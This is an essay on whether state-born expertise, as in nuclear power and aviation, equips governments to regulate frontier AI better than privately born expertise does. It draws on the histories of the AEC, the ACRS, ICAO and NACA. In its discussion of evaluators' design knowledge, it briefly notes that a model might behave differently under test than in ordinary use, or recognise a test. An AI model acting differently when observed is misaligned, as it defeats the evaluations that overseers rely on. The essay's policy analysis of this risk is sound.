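# State-born nuclear and aviation expertise versus privately born frontier AI expertise

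## Why it might matter where expertise began

Committees of experts nominated by governments draft or approve much of the world's safety guidance for nuclear power and civil aviation, which intergovernmental organizations then issue. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) are among the proposals for something similar for artificial intelligence. However, nuclear expertise began in state weapons programs and aviation expertise grew with military support, while expertise in building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, arose mainly inside companies. This difference may change what governments can bring to such a committee.

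Suppose the United Kingdom has to nominate someone to an international committee on nuclear safety. It can choose from its national nuclear laboratory or its nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), whose specialists assess reactors for a living. ONR already coordinates the country's comments on draft international standards, according to ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. The choice would be harder for a committee on frontier AI. Regulators of medical devices or data protection have had little reason to employ people who have trained a large model. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but companies built them. University researchers understand the theory but seldom have the computing power to work at the same scale. Most of the people who have built these models work at the companies and, if nominated, would be writing rules for their own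 employers.

### The organizations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. Its statute also empowers it to establish or adopt safety standards. Madsen's *Know the IAEA Safety Standards* describes these as an international consensus on what a high level of safety is, and regulation itself as a national responsibility. The standards are advisory, whereas the international conventions on nuclear safety are binding, according to ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators. Five committees review and approve the draft standards. Governments nominate a senior representative to each committee under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards* sets out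 the duties of the commission above them, which is made up of senior officials from national regulators.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 member states, established by the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty. It manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in nineteen annexes to that treaty. A new standard or practice typically takes about two years to go from proposal to adoption. A body of nineteen people with experience in aeronautics, nominated by governments, considers the technical text and recommends it to ICAO's governing council, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. The groups that do the detailed work generally consist of experts from both states and industry, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

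Consensus standards come from another kind of organization, the best known being the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards organizations, some state-run and some private. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and company employees do much of the drafting. "Consensus" here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, which can fall short of unanimity. In 2023 Ho and colleagues counted ISO and IEC among the bodies already setting early norms for AI, but saw little accompanying oversight or certification. A firm can put its knowledge into these standards directly, through its own staff, while expert committees like those of the IAEA or ICAO rely more on the knowledge of the people governments nominate.

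### What a nominee can bring

State-born expertise is know-how that people first developed as government employees or under government funding and direction. Privately born expertise is know-how that people first developed inside companies, with the companies' own money and for their own products. Some people fit neither label, such as a university scientist who chooses her own problems and lives on public grants. A good deal of the mathematics behind modern AI came from people in roughly that position. Companies added the practical knowledge of how to train and run very large models. The labels also describe only where expertise began. Many reactor designers now work for companies, and a government can hire an engineer who learned the trade at an AI developer.

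The word "expertise" covers different kinds of knowledge that a committee needs. Suppose its members want to forbid the release of any model that could give a novice real help in making a nerve agent. To define "real help", someone has to know which steps are hard and which are already in textbooks. This is hazard knowledge, meaning knowledge of what could cause mass harm and how. A military chemist may have plenty of it and know nothing about AI.

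Once the rule exists, someone has to check a developer's claim that its model complies. Checking independently requires testing capacity, meaning people, tools and facilities. This capacity belongs to an institution more than to a person. A nominee "brings" it in that they can ask colleagues at home to run the experiment.

Judging whether the test means anything takes design knowledge, which is knowing how a system is built and why it behaves as it does. Evaluators need it to work out whether a user could remove the safeguard with a little further training, or whether the model might behave differently under test than in ordinary use. The argument about origin is strongest here because companies built up this knowledge first, whereas governments had studied chemical weapons long before anyone trained a large language model.

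Besides knowledge, a nominee can bring independence from the firms that the rules will bind. An engineer on leave from an AI developer may be the best-informed person in the room but still hold shares in the company or expect to return to it. Where only companies teach design knowledge, a government may have to give up some independence to get it, and more training does not obviously solve that problem.

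### Knowledge that does not travel well

How much it matters where expertise began depends partly on how easily know-how moves from one place to another. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called what people know but cannot fully put into words tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, both sociologists at Edinburgh, applied the idea to nuclear weapons design in a 1995 study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They define explicit knowledge as whatever people can formulate in words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has formulated completely, and perhaps nobody could. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but nobody teaches a child to ride with just a list of instructions.

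MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories and found that bomb design, though full of equations, also depends on skill that is hard to write down. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating an explosion, but they said that even the best programs left out parts of the physics and that knowing which results to trust took judgment. One had tried and failed to write a classified textbook that would make all of this explicit. A newcomer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

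The Soviet bomb is the best-known illustration. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Missing tacit knowledge does not explain all of the delay, because part of it came from having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that someone might build a crude weapon by a simpler route, and that some of the relevant skills can come from civilian nuclear power. Still, a very good written description was clearly not enough by itself.

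If the knowledge behind frontier AI is tacit, a government cannot acquire it by demanding documents. It would need the people who have it, or years of practice.

### Judging without building

A committee member does not have to build anything, though. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguished contributory expertise, which lets someone add to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which lets someone question and judge its practitioners without being able to do what they do. Collins and Evans are sociologists, and they had in mind what they themselves needed to talk usefully with scientists and analyze their work. The standard example is Collins himself, who spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist, he can discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he cannot perform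 the experiments or work through the mathematics.

Collins and Evans also considered who should combine two bodies of expertise, using a case studied by the sociologist Brian Wynne. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated hill pastures in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists were reluctant to take advice from the local sheep farmers, who knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills. The best answer would have drawn on both groups. Collins and Evans argued that only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field for this to happen, but only that side can take responsibility for combining the two.

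On a frontier AI committee, this would mean that a nominee who has never trained a model could write sound rules with help from company engineers, provided the nominee understood enough to absorb what the engineers know and notice what they leave out. A nominee without that understanding would have to leave the work to the engineers, so the companies would in effect write the rules even though the government held the seat.

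If a committee's work depends on tacit design knowledge, only people who have built frontier models can supply it, and most of them work for the firms. If interactional expertise is enough, a government can train people to judge models it cannot build. I suspect the kind of expertise needed varies from rule to rule.

Regulators can set a deadline for reporting accidents with little knowledge of how models work, but they need a lot of it to write a rule on how far to trust a test that the model may have recognized as a test.

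People acquire interactional expertise through long contact with practitioners, and most frontier AI practitioners work at companies. A government that wants to train judges may therefore need the companies' cooperation, or a law that gives its staff access. The training may still fail. Collins and Evans admit that some sociologists of science, including themselves, never learned certain fields well enough to analyze them to their own satisfaction.

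### The argument from origin, and its rival

The argument that origin matters is that where expertise began determines where the experienced people, facilities and records are, which determines what a committee's nominees know and therefore what the committee can write without depending on firms.

In the nuclear case, the explanation would be that state programs left governments with trained staff, laboratories and decades of test results. A nominee who came up through those institutions can look at a manufacturer's figures and say they seem wrong. In the AI case, the companies have the computing clusters, the notes on failed experiments and the people who remember them. A nominee knows what the companies publish or choose to disclose, so the committee either keeps its rules general or takes the details from the firms.

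Any step in this argument could fail. People change employers, governments can buy computers, and a legislature can compel a company to hand over records, though these contain only what its staff can put into writing. A nominee may learn to judge AI systems without having built them. The committee may also need less expertise than the argument assumes, because it can set a required result and leave each firm to show how it meets it. Someone must then check the firm's evidence, so this approach depends heavily on testing capacity.

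The rival view is that origin matters much less than continued public investment. The work on tacit knowledge gives this view some of its best support. Skills decay when people stop practicing them, as MacKenzie and Spinardi stress, and can die out if no new generation learns them. A government that invented a technology and then stopped funding it would be left with old reports and retired staff, while one that arrived late could hire experienced people, give them equipment and keep them. When Trager and colleagues urge states to build their own capacity to regulate AI, they assume that states can do so.

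The pace of change in frontier AI is a difficulty for the rival view. Ten years is a tolerable time to train a specialist if designs stay in service for decades, but it is a long time in a field where a specialist who leaves a company may soon be out of date. Public investment would therefore have to pay for continuing contact with new models as well as for staff.

The two views are hard to tell apart in the nuclear case because many of the governments that started the work also kept paying for it. A capable nuclear regulator in a country with a weapons program fits either view. Cases with either state origin or sustained public investment, but not both, are more useful. Evidence for the argument from origin would include regulators in privately born fields that spent heavily for years and still had to take the firms' word on technical questions. It would also include regulators with staff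 from state programs catching errors that equally well-funded regulators without such staff missed.

Evidence for the rival view would include countries that never had a weapons program but have nuclear regulators able to overrule a manufacturer, state-born fields in which public knowledge declined after budget cuts, and government AI testing institutes that began with almost nothing and within a few years found serious faults that developers had missed. The institutes' findings would need careful interpretation, because an institute might find such faults through its knowledge of hazards, such as what a weapons maker would ask, and still be unable to tell why the model answered.

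## Histories of nuclear expertise: from weapons programs to safety regulators

Many of the people who first judged whether American reactors were safe had learned about reactors in the wartime bomb project. The historian Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states still held most of the risky nuclear technology in the mid-1950s. But private companies did much of the work on it.

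### Government money, company engineers

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The US Army directed and paid for the project from 1942, but companies and universities did most of the work. The chemical company Du Pont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California managed Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons.

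The companies brought their own know-how. Du Pont's engineers had learned to leave spare capacity in commercial chemical plants, and at Hanford they insisted on room for about a third more fuel than the physicists thought the first large reactor needed. Soon after the reactor started up in September 1944, it lost power because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. Only the extra fuel allowed it to run as planned.

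The expertise that came out of Hanford was still state-born, since the government had paid for it and directed it, but few of the people who had it were civil servants. The government owned the plant. When Du Pont left in 1946, General Electric took over the same reactors, and in return the government gave it a nuclear laboratory near its base in Schenectady, New York. Similarly, in 1948 the University of California asked to give up running Sandia, the laboratory that turned bomb designs into weapons for production. *Atomic Shield*, an official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how an executive from Bell Telephone Laboratories inspected Sandia, found much of its output amateurish and thought a good industrial contractor could fix it within a year. Western Electric, a sister company of Bell Laboratories, then took the contract. Both times the government changed the contractor and kept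 the plant. By contrast, an AI developer that stopped working with a government today would normally keep the computers, the records and the models.

Congress made this ownership a legal monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five commissioners. The government alone could own fissionable material and the facilities for making and using it (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). Everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors needed a security investigation, and a new category of secret, "restricted data", covered atomic information. For the next eight years, an American who wanted to learn how to build a reactor more or less had to work for the government or one of its contractors.

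Despite its monopoly, the AEC could not get all the people it wanted. In 1948 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, spent months looking for someone to direct reactor development and complained that few people in industry had both the qualifications and the pioneering urge. Du Pont's president doubted that the country had enough competent physicists and engineers for all the reactors the AEC was planning.

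### The first safety committee

In June 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee to assess the hazards of reactors that its own laboratories and contractors proposed. Edward Teller, a University of Chicago physicist who had spent the war at Los Alamos, chaired it. Other members included John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had helped Du Pont with the Hanford reactors, and Abel Wolman, a sanitary engineer at Johns Hopkins University. The members were part-time consultants who met only twenty times in six years. They had no laboratory of their own, so they could check mainly the reasoning and arithmetic themselves and depended on the AEC's laboratories for experiments.

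Teller thought trial and error was too dangerous for reactors, because one error might endanger a city. The committee instead asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety devices would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse one. If they could, the designers had to do the analysis again. The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience and resigned after one meeting. He had a point, but there was hardly any experience to use. Teller later remarked that the committee was about as popular as a traffic cop, and as necessary, according to NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the present American regulator.)

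For example, in 1948 Walter Zinn, the director of Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, wanted to know how powerful a reactor he could run there. One candidate was a research reactor for testing materials under intense neutron bombardment, designed to run at 30,000 kilowatts. Zinn had worked out from the committee's criteria that a 1,600-kilowatt version would be safe at Argonne, as would a 5,000-kilowatt reactor of another type.

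The committee had a rule of thumb for the area around a reactor that its operators must control:

R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The rule assumed that half the radioactive products of fission escaped in a cloud, with no building to hold them in, and that someone at the edge of the area received 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. A 1,000-kilowatt reactor would need a radius of about a third of a mile, the 30,000-kilowatt reactor about 1.7 miles, and a large modern power station about 17 miles.

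A larger "hazard area" surrounded this one. People could live there, but large towns were undesirable. The committee had no formula for the hazard area's size, because weather, water and earthquakes all mattered. It was uneasy about hazards within 12 miles of a 1,000-kilowatt reactor and within 24 miles of a 4,000-kilowatt one. Argonne was uncomfortably close to Chicago, and after four hours of discussion in September 1948, Teller told Zinn's staff that the committee was unlikely to recommend more than 1,000 kilowatts there.

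The committee did favor a remote testing ground. AEC staff looked at about twenty sites and at first preferred Fort Peck, Montana. The US Geological Survey then pointed out the advantages of land near Pocatello, Idaho, and an engineering firm hired by the AEC agreed. Teller's committee accepted the Idaho site on February 17, 1949, and the AEC approved it the next day. Montana's politicians complained that the firm's representatives had spent only one snowy day in the town near Fort Peck, but the decision stood.

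State experts worked quickly here largely because the AEC owned the reactors. It could move a project across the country without winning a lawsuit or persuading a company to hand over its designs. Experts with a common background still disagreed. The AEC's General Advisory Committee, whose members included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, thought Teller's group had exaggerated the consequences of an accident and perhaps held back reactor development without good reason.

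Company engineers also changed how the public was protected from reactor accidents. General Electric was designing a reactor for the government at West Milton, New York, within about thirty miles of Albany, and enclosed it in a large steel shell. Reactor safety gradually came to depend more on this kind of containment and less on distance from populated areas, and nearly all later American power reactors had it.

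### From submarines to power stations

The Navy's submarine program turned reactor physics into a product that companies knew how to make. In 1948 engineers under Harold Etherington concluded that a water-cooled reactor could drive a submarine if someone solved problems such as corrosion and the choice of metals. Westinghouse agreed that December to build a prototype. Etherington's group at Argonne listed tests to hand over to the company, and Westinghouse staff learned by carrying them out. Captain Hyman Rickover's naval team supervised and often pushed both groups to go faster.

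The same team led the project to build Shippingport, a power station in Pennsylvania that opened in 1957. Westinghouse designed the reactor, the AEC owned it and a local utility ran the station. Atomic Insights' *Rockwell’s perspective on the history of nuclear power regulation* follows the career of one engineer, Ted Rockwell. He began as a troubleshooter at wartime Oak Ridge, joined Rickover, and became technical director during the Nautilus submarine and Shippingport projects. In 1964 he and some naval colleagues set up a private engineering firm.

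General Electric drew heavily on Argonne's research into boiling-water reactors, then built an experimental one at its own laboratory in California. In August 1957 this reactor became the first privately owned one to receive an operating license. By then General Electric and Westinghouse both had design knowledge first developed under government contract, and both were selling reactors. Although the expertise had started in government programs, the government kept a clear lead only where it continued to run laboratories and test reactors.

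### The AEC as promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the federal monopoly on reactors by letting companies own and operate them under license. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to develop weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. A main reason for combining them was that skilled people were scarce, and a separate regulator would have had to recruit from the same small pool.

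Harold Price, the lawyer in charge of the regulatory staff, began by taking over a hazards group of one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year it had fourteen professionals. Clifford Beck, who became its chief, had worked on the Manhattan Project and at Oak Ridge before starting a reactor program at a university. Rogers McCullough came on leave from Monsanto, a chemical company, to be Price's deputy for about a year.

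McCullough also remained chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), and his dual role worried some of its members. The AEC had formed the ACRS in 1953 by merging Teller's committee with one on reactor locations, whose members came from industry as well as science. Its members in 1956 included Harvey Brooks of Harvard, Manson Benedict of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Donald Rogers of the Allied Chemical and Dye Corporation. Like Teller's group, they were part-time advisers. Neither they nor Price's staff could run experiments, though the AEC's laboratories could. Applicants had to supply their own calculations.

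Some of the knowledge behind the new rules came from outside the bomb program. Doctors and scientists had studied the harm from X-rays since the 1890s, and in 1934 a committee of professional societies and X-ray equipment makers proposed the first American numerical limit on exposure. The AEC took its limits from the committee's successor. For the steel vessels that hold reactor cores, it could use a code that mechanical engineers had first published in 1915, after many boiler accidents. Writing standards for the novel parts of a reactor was much harder, so the AEC judged those parts case by case.

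Officials who knew the hazards well could still choose light rules. Price's staff first drafted detailed requirements for how companies should account for plutonium and enriched uranium. The commissioners found the draft too exacting, and the final version left most of them out. Price argued that the material was worth more than gold, so companies would guard it. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, pointed out that an enemy might collect enough for a weapon. Few agencies understood that risk better than the AEC, but it still adopted the rule.

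### The Lagoona Beach reactor

The problem with the AEC's double role became public in 1956. In January a consortium led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces at least as much fuel as it uses. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool it. The most similar reactor in the United States was EBR-I, a much smaller experimental one that Argonne ran in Idaho.

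Reactor designers want the nuclear reaction to slow down as the core heats up, because the reactor then partly controls itself. In EBR-I the reaction had sometimes sped up instead, and in November 1955 Argonne's scientists ran a risky experiment to find out why. The fuel rods bent in the heat and the reaction sped up. The operator misunderstood an order and began shutting the reactor down by the slower of two methods, and within two seconds part of the core had melted.

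An Argonne physicist described the accident to members of the ACRS the following March. The consortium's consultant, Hans Bethe, had led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos, so people trained by the state program advised both the consortium and the AEC. In June the ACRS told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public. It called for more experiments and criticized the AEC's own breeder research as inadequate. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site first.

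Price's staff were more optimistic, and the consortium promised to do many of the tests. In early August the commissioners voted three to one for a construction permit, which they labeled "conditional". As Walker and Wellock recount, Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on this basis, but he feared that waiting might delay "a very important program". Strauss had already told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the ACRS report and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential.

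Because the government owned EBR-I, the ACRS had evidence from the reactor that no company could withhold. But the AEC could keep the committee's conclusions from the public and go ahead despite them. Brooks had warned that new reactors often produce serious surprises in details that look trivial. In October 1966, three years after the Lagoona Beach reactor first ran, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The accident supports Brooks's warning, although it does not prove that the AEC was wrong to think the public would be safe.

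### A separate regulator

Congress reacted in 1957 by making the ACRS a statutory body and requiring it to publish its reports on license applications. Congressional staff also considered splitting the AEC in two but advised against it for the time being, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work.

The AEC also lost credibility over fallout from bomb tests. It funded important research on the subject but regularly interpreted the results in the most reassuring way, which critics linked to its responsibility for weapons. In 1961 it removed its regulatory staff from the general manager's control, and two years later it gave them separate offices, but they still answered to the same commissioners.

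The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's research and weapons work. Both opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) moved to the NRC intact (NRC, *ACRS History*), but the national laboratories went to the research agency and later to the Department of Energy. The NRC therefore gained independence from the promoters of nuclear power but lost direct control of the best public test facilities. It has since commissioned research from the laboratories, which is slower than owning them but far better than relying on a manufacturer's figures.

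This independence was never complete or permanent, because a government with decades of expertise can still change how freely its experts may use it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, the first such dismissal in the agency's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), an energy policy group in Washington, says the current overhaul is meant to make licensing faster, more efficient and more consistent.

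### Britain, France and Finland

Britain separated regulation from promotion earlier, though only in part. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in Cumbria, caught fire while making plutonium for weapons. The UK Atomic Energy Authority both ran the site and developed the country's reactors. William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb and sat on the Authority's board, chaired the inquiry. He had the knowledge but was not an outsider, and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report secret. An act of 1959 set up an inspectorate to license commercial reactors, but the Authority, which had the most nuclear experience in the country, did not need licenses for its own sites until 1990.

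France also started with a single state body, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), founded in 1945, which worked on both weapons and reactors. Its engineers developed a gas-cooled reactor, but in 1969 the government abandoned that design for power stations in favor of American water-cooled reactors, which a French company built under license from Westinghouse. France's state-born experts thus had to learn a design from a private firm that had learned it largely through US Navy funding. In 1976 the CEA gathered its safety specialists into an institute that advised the regulator, then part of the industry ministry. The institute stayed in the CEA until 2002, and the regulator became an independent authority in 2006.

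Finland never had a weapons program. It bought two reactors from the Soviet Union and two from Sweden, and all four were running by the early 1980s. The Finns insisted that the Soviet reactors have a containment building, which the standard Soviet design lacked. The Finnish regulator, STUK, can get its own safety calculations from a state-owned research center. In 2009 STUK and its British and French counterparts told the French manufacturer of a new reactor that the reactor's safety controls were not separate enough from its ordinary controls, and the manufacturer had to change the design.

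Finland is good evidence that steady public investment can make up for not having invented a technology. It is weaker evidence that a technology's origin does not matter at all, because Finnish engineers based their early requirements on design criteria published by the AEC. Finland could do without a weapons program of its own partly because another government had turned the results of its program into public rules. It is unclear which government could do the same today for a country that wanted to regulate frontier AI.

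### What the histories leave open

These histories show clearly how one event led to another. They trace Beck's path from the Manhattan Project to the AEC's hazards staff, and the path of data from a melted core in Idaho to a committee's objection to a reactor in Michigan. They show less clearly what people knew but never wrote down. Price complained that the ACRS letter on Lagoona Beach would mislead anyone who had not heard the discussions around it, and historians have to rely mostly on the letters.

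Some of the best accounts also come from the regulator's own historians. Mazuzan and Walker state that the NRC placed no restrictions on their access to documents or on their conclusions, and their book strongly criticizes the AEC. But a history of one agency tends to explain events by what that agency knew and decided, and may leave out what the companies knew.

No country left private companies to develop the first reactors with their own money, so history cannot show how well governments would have regulated nuclear power if companies had invented it. Governments might have hired engineers from Westinghouse, bought a few reactors for testing and caught up within ten years, or they might have spent those years accepting the manufacturers' calculations. The American, British and French records do not help decide between these possibilities, because all three governments also kept paying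 for laboratories and staff.

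## Histories of aviation expertise: private inventors, military money and public regulators

Aviation comes closer than nuclear power to the missing case of a dangerous technology that private individuals developed first with their own money. Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers in Dayton, Ohio, paid for their work themselves. They tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they had built and first flew under power in December 1903. Nine days earlier, Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had launched a piloted machine from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it had crashed into the river. The US government had put $50,000 into Langley's work. Roland recounts in *Model Research*, a history of American aeronautical research, that officials then avoided any spending that might remind the public of it.

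### Armies and laboratories

Armies soon became the main customers. The US Army contracted for its first airplane about four years after the Wrights' first flight, and the navy received its first regular appropriation for aviation, $25,000, in 1911. European governments spent much more. According to NASA, when war broke out in 1914, France reportedly had 1,400 airplanes, Germany 1,000, Russia 800 and the United States 23. Civil aviation then began partly with military aircraft left over from the war. According to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1919*, the first airline with a sustained daily passenger service flew modified military biplanes between Berlin and Weimar.

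Research money came from both public and private sources. The French army had a laboratory near Paris, while Gustave Eiffel studied aerodynamics at his tower and later in laboratories elsewhere in the city. Government, industry and private associations funded the University of Göttingen's laboratory in Germany.

Britain set up an Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in 1909. Its scientists, engineers and military representatives supervised research at the National Physical Laboratory and advised the Admiralty and the War Office. The state also had the Royal Aircraft Factory at Farnborough, which designed, built and tested airplanes. The Factory grew out of the army's balloon works and took that name in 1912, though Roland describes it as an offshoot of the laboratory dating from 1909. In 1916 private manufacturers and their allies in Parliament attacked the Factory as a state competitor. It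 stopped designing aircraft for production and concentrated on research. The government thus chose to give up some of its own design knowledge.

The American equivalent was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which Congress created in March 1915 through a rider to a naval spending bill. Campaigners had wanted a national laboratory, but some congressmen feared that a new bureau would keep growing, so the NACA began with $5,000 a year. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the navy, argued that government members should always control the committee, because private members' interests would be "more or less commercial". The draft bill allowed seven government members and up to seven others. Roosevelt wanted only three others, and the sponsors settled on five.

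The first twelve members were four serving officers, four civilian officials and four professors, and none came from an aircraft manufacturer. The government could leave manufacturers out because catching up with them was still cheap. In 1912 the naval officer who drew up the plan for a laboratory had estimated that $200,000 would be enough to start one if it could use existing buildings.

### From the Paris Convention to the Federal Aviation Agency

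International aviation rules grew out of wartime cooperation. In 1917 France, Britain, Italy and the United States set up an Inter-Allied Aviation Committee to coordinate aircraft production, standardize airplanes and engines, and consider the limits of commercial flying. It dissolved in 1918, but it was the origin of the Aeronautical Commission at the Paris peace conference, according to ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention*. Twelve countries sat on the commission, which had legal, technical and military sub-commissions. The commission spent much of its time on how to stop Germany from rebuilding an air force.

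For civil aviation, the delegates worked from British and French drafts. They held their first working session on March 17, 1919, and in late May General Seely, Britain's under-secretary of state for air, told the House of Commons that they had agreed on a fifty-six-page document (Hansard, 1919). A cable published as *Harry S. Knapp to Robert Lansing* shows that they were still negotiating over reservations in July. Twenty-seven states signed in October.

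The Paris Convention gave each state sovereignty over its airspace and had an annex on certificates of airworthiness, which declare an aircraft fit to fly. It also created a permanent body, the International Commission for Air Navigation, to keep the technical annexes up to date. The commission had seven technical sub-commissions and two committees of experts. Albert Roper, a French lawyer who had helped start the process, was its secretary general for twenty-five years. When asked about Roper's exact duties, one person replied that Roper was the commission itself, according to Traces de France's *Aux origines de l'OACI* (2023).

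The U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919) made the convention available to senators, but the United States never ratified it. Federal regulation, which the industry had asked for, came with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Unregulated aircraft and unlicensed pilots were common, and companies with money in air transport pressed the government to set safety standards, according to *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, published by the present regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Industry leaders believed that the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without such standards, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies* explains. This commercial motive made the regulator's work easier, because the companies that had to comply also wanted passengers to trust the rules.

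The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, writing traffic rules and running navigation aids. The department had few aviation specialists, so it assigned airways to the Bureau of Lighthouses, research to the Bureau of Standards and air maps to the Coast and Geodetic Survey. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped persuade Congress to pass the Act, ran the new Aeronautics Branch and issued its first regulations on December 31, 1926, less than five months after taking office. A government can evidently write basic rules quickly for a technology it did not invent, but these rules dealt mainly with licensing, marking and traffic, which required much less design knowledge than judging a modern airliner does.

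In 1944 delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago and agreed on the convention that created ICAO. They drew on the Paris commission's technical work to draft the annexes. Roper became ICAO's first secretary general. Edward Warner, the first president of its council, had been a physicist at the NACA's laboratory, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the navy's assistant secretary for aeronautics. By then someone could become one of aviation's best-known experts largely through public service.

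Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Military and civil aircraft had shared the same airspace under separate authorities, and Congress wanted one agency to manage it. The agency also took over writing safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board. Its first administrator was Elwood Quesada, a retired Air Force general. It became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967.

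### How many were military men?

Many of the early officials had served in the armed forces, but a firm count is possible only for small groups such as the NACA, where four of the twelve members were serving officers. Both American members of the wartime committee, Major General Mason Patrick and Colonel Halsey Dunwoody, were army officers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*. Patrick went on to the Aeronautical Commission in Paris. Knapp, who sent the July cable, was an admiral. MacCracken had flown for the army in 1917. Roper joined the infantry in 1914, moved to the flying corps and ended the war commanding a fighter squadron, according to ICAO's *Albert Roper (France)*.

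Less is recorded about the people who wrote the technical details. ICAO's history of the Paris Convention describes Roper's role but names none of the technical sub-commission's members. Chicago had hundreds of delegates and advisers, so two well-documented careers are too few to represent the rest.

Even a complete list would need careful interpretation, because by 1919 a large share of European men of Roper's age had served in the military. Military service also didn't imply knowledge of aircraft design. Roper's doctorate was in law, and Patrick had spent his career as an army engineer before he took charge of American aviation in France in 1918. Such men had learned in the military how to organize flying on a large scale and what went wrong when they did. They had also made contact with their counterparts in allied countries, which may have mattered as much for an international committee.

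### Knowledge from research and from running the airspace

The NACA opened a laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia, in 1920. NASA's *110 Years Ago* describes how the agency's research centers served both civil and military aviation over the following decades. In 1933, NACA engineers published measurements of 78 related wing sections tested in a pressurized wind tunnel. A designer could choose a section from these public measurements, and a government engineer could check the designer's lift and drag figures against them. The manufacturer still knew more about its own airplane, but it no longer controlled all the evidence about how wings behave.

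Regulators could also learn from public research that they did not know enough to write a rule. In the early 1970s more passengers were surviving the impact of crashes but then facing fire. The FAA started three separate rulemakings on the flammability, smoke and toxic fumes of cabin materials. Further research showed that small laboratory tests bore little resemblance to a full-scale airplane fire, and the FAA withdrew the proposals in 1977. The National Research Council later criticized the agency for starting the rules without adequate data. But without the research, the agency might have adopted a test that did not reflect how materials burn in a real cabin fire.

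Government test pilots also checked new aircraft by flying them before the regulator approved them, so the pilots could notice heavy controls or a confusing cockpit without relying on the manufacturer's report.

Air traffic control taught governments how aircraft and crews behave in everyday use. It too began privately in the United States, where a group of airlines opened a center at Newark in 1935, the first to control traffic between airports. The federal government took over the following year. Controllers learned how far apart aircraft had to fly, what pilots did when a radio failed, and how a storm could upset a day's schedule. Nobody had to disclose this to the government, because the controllers were its own staff.

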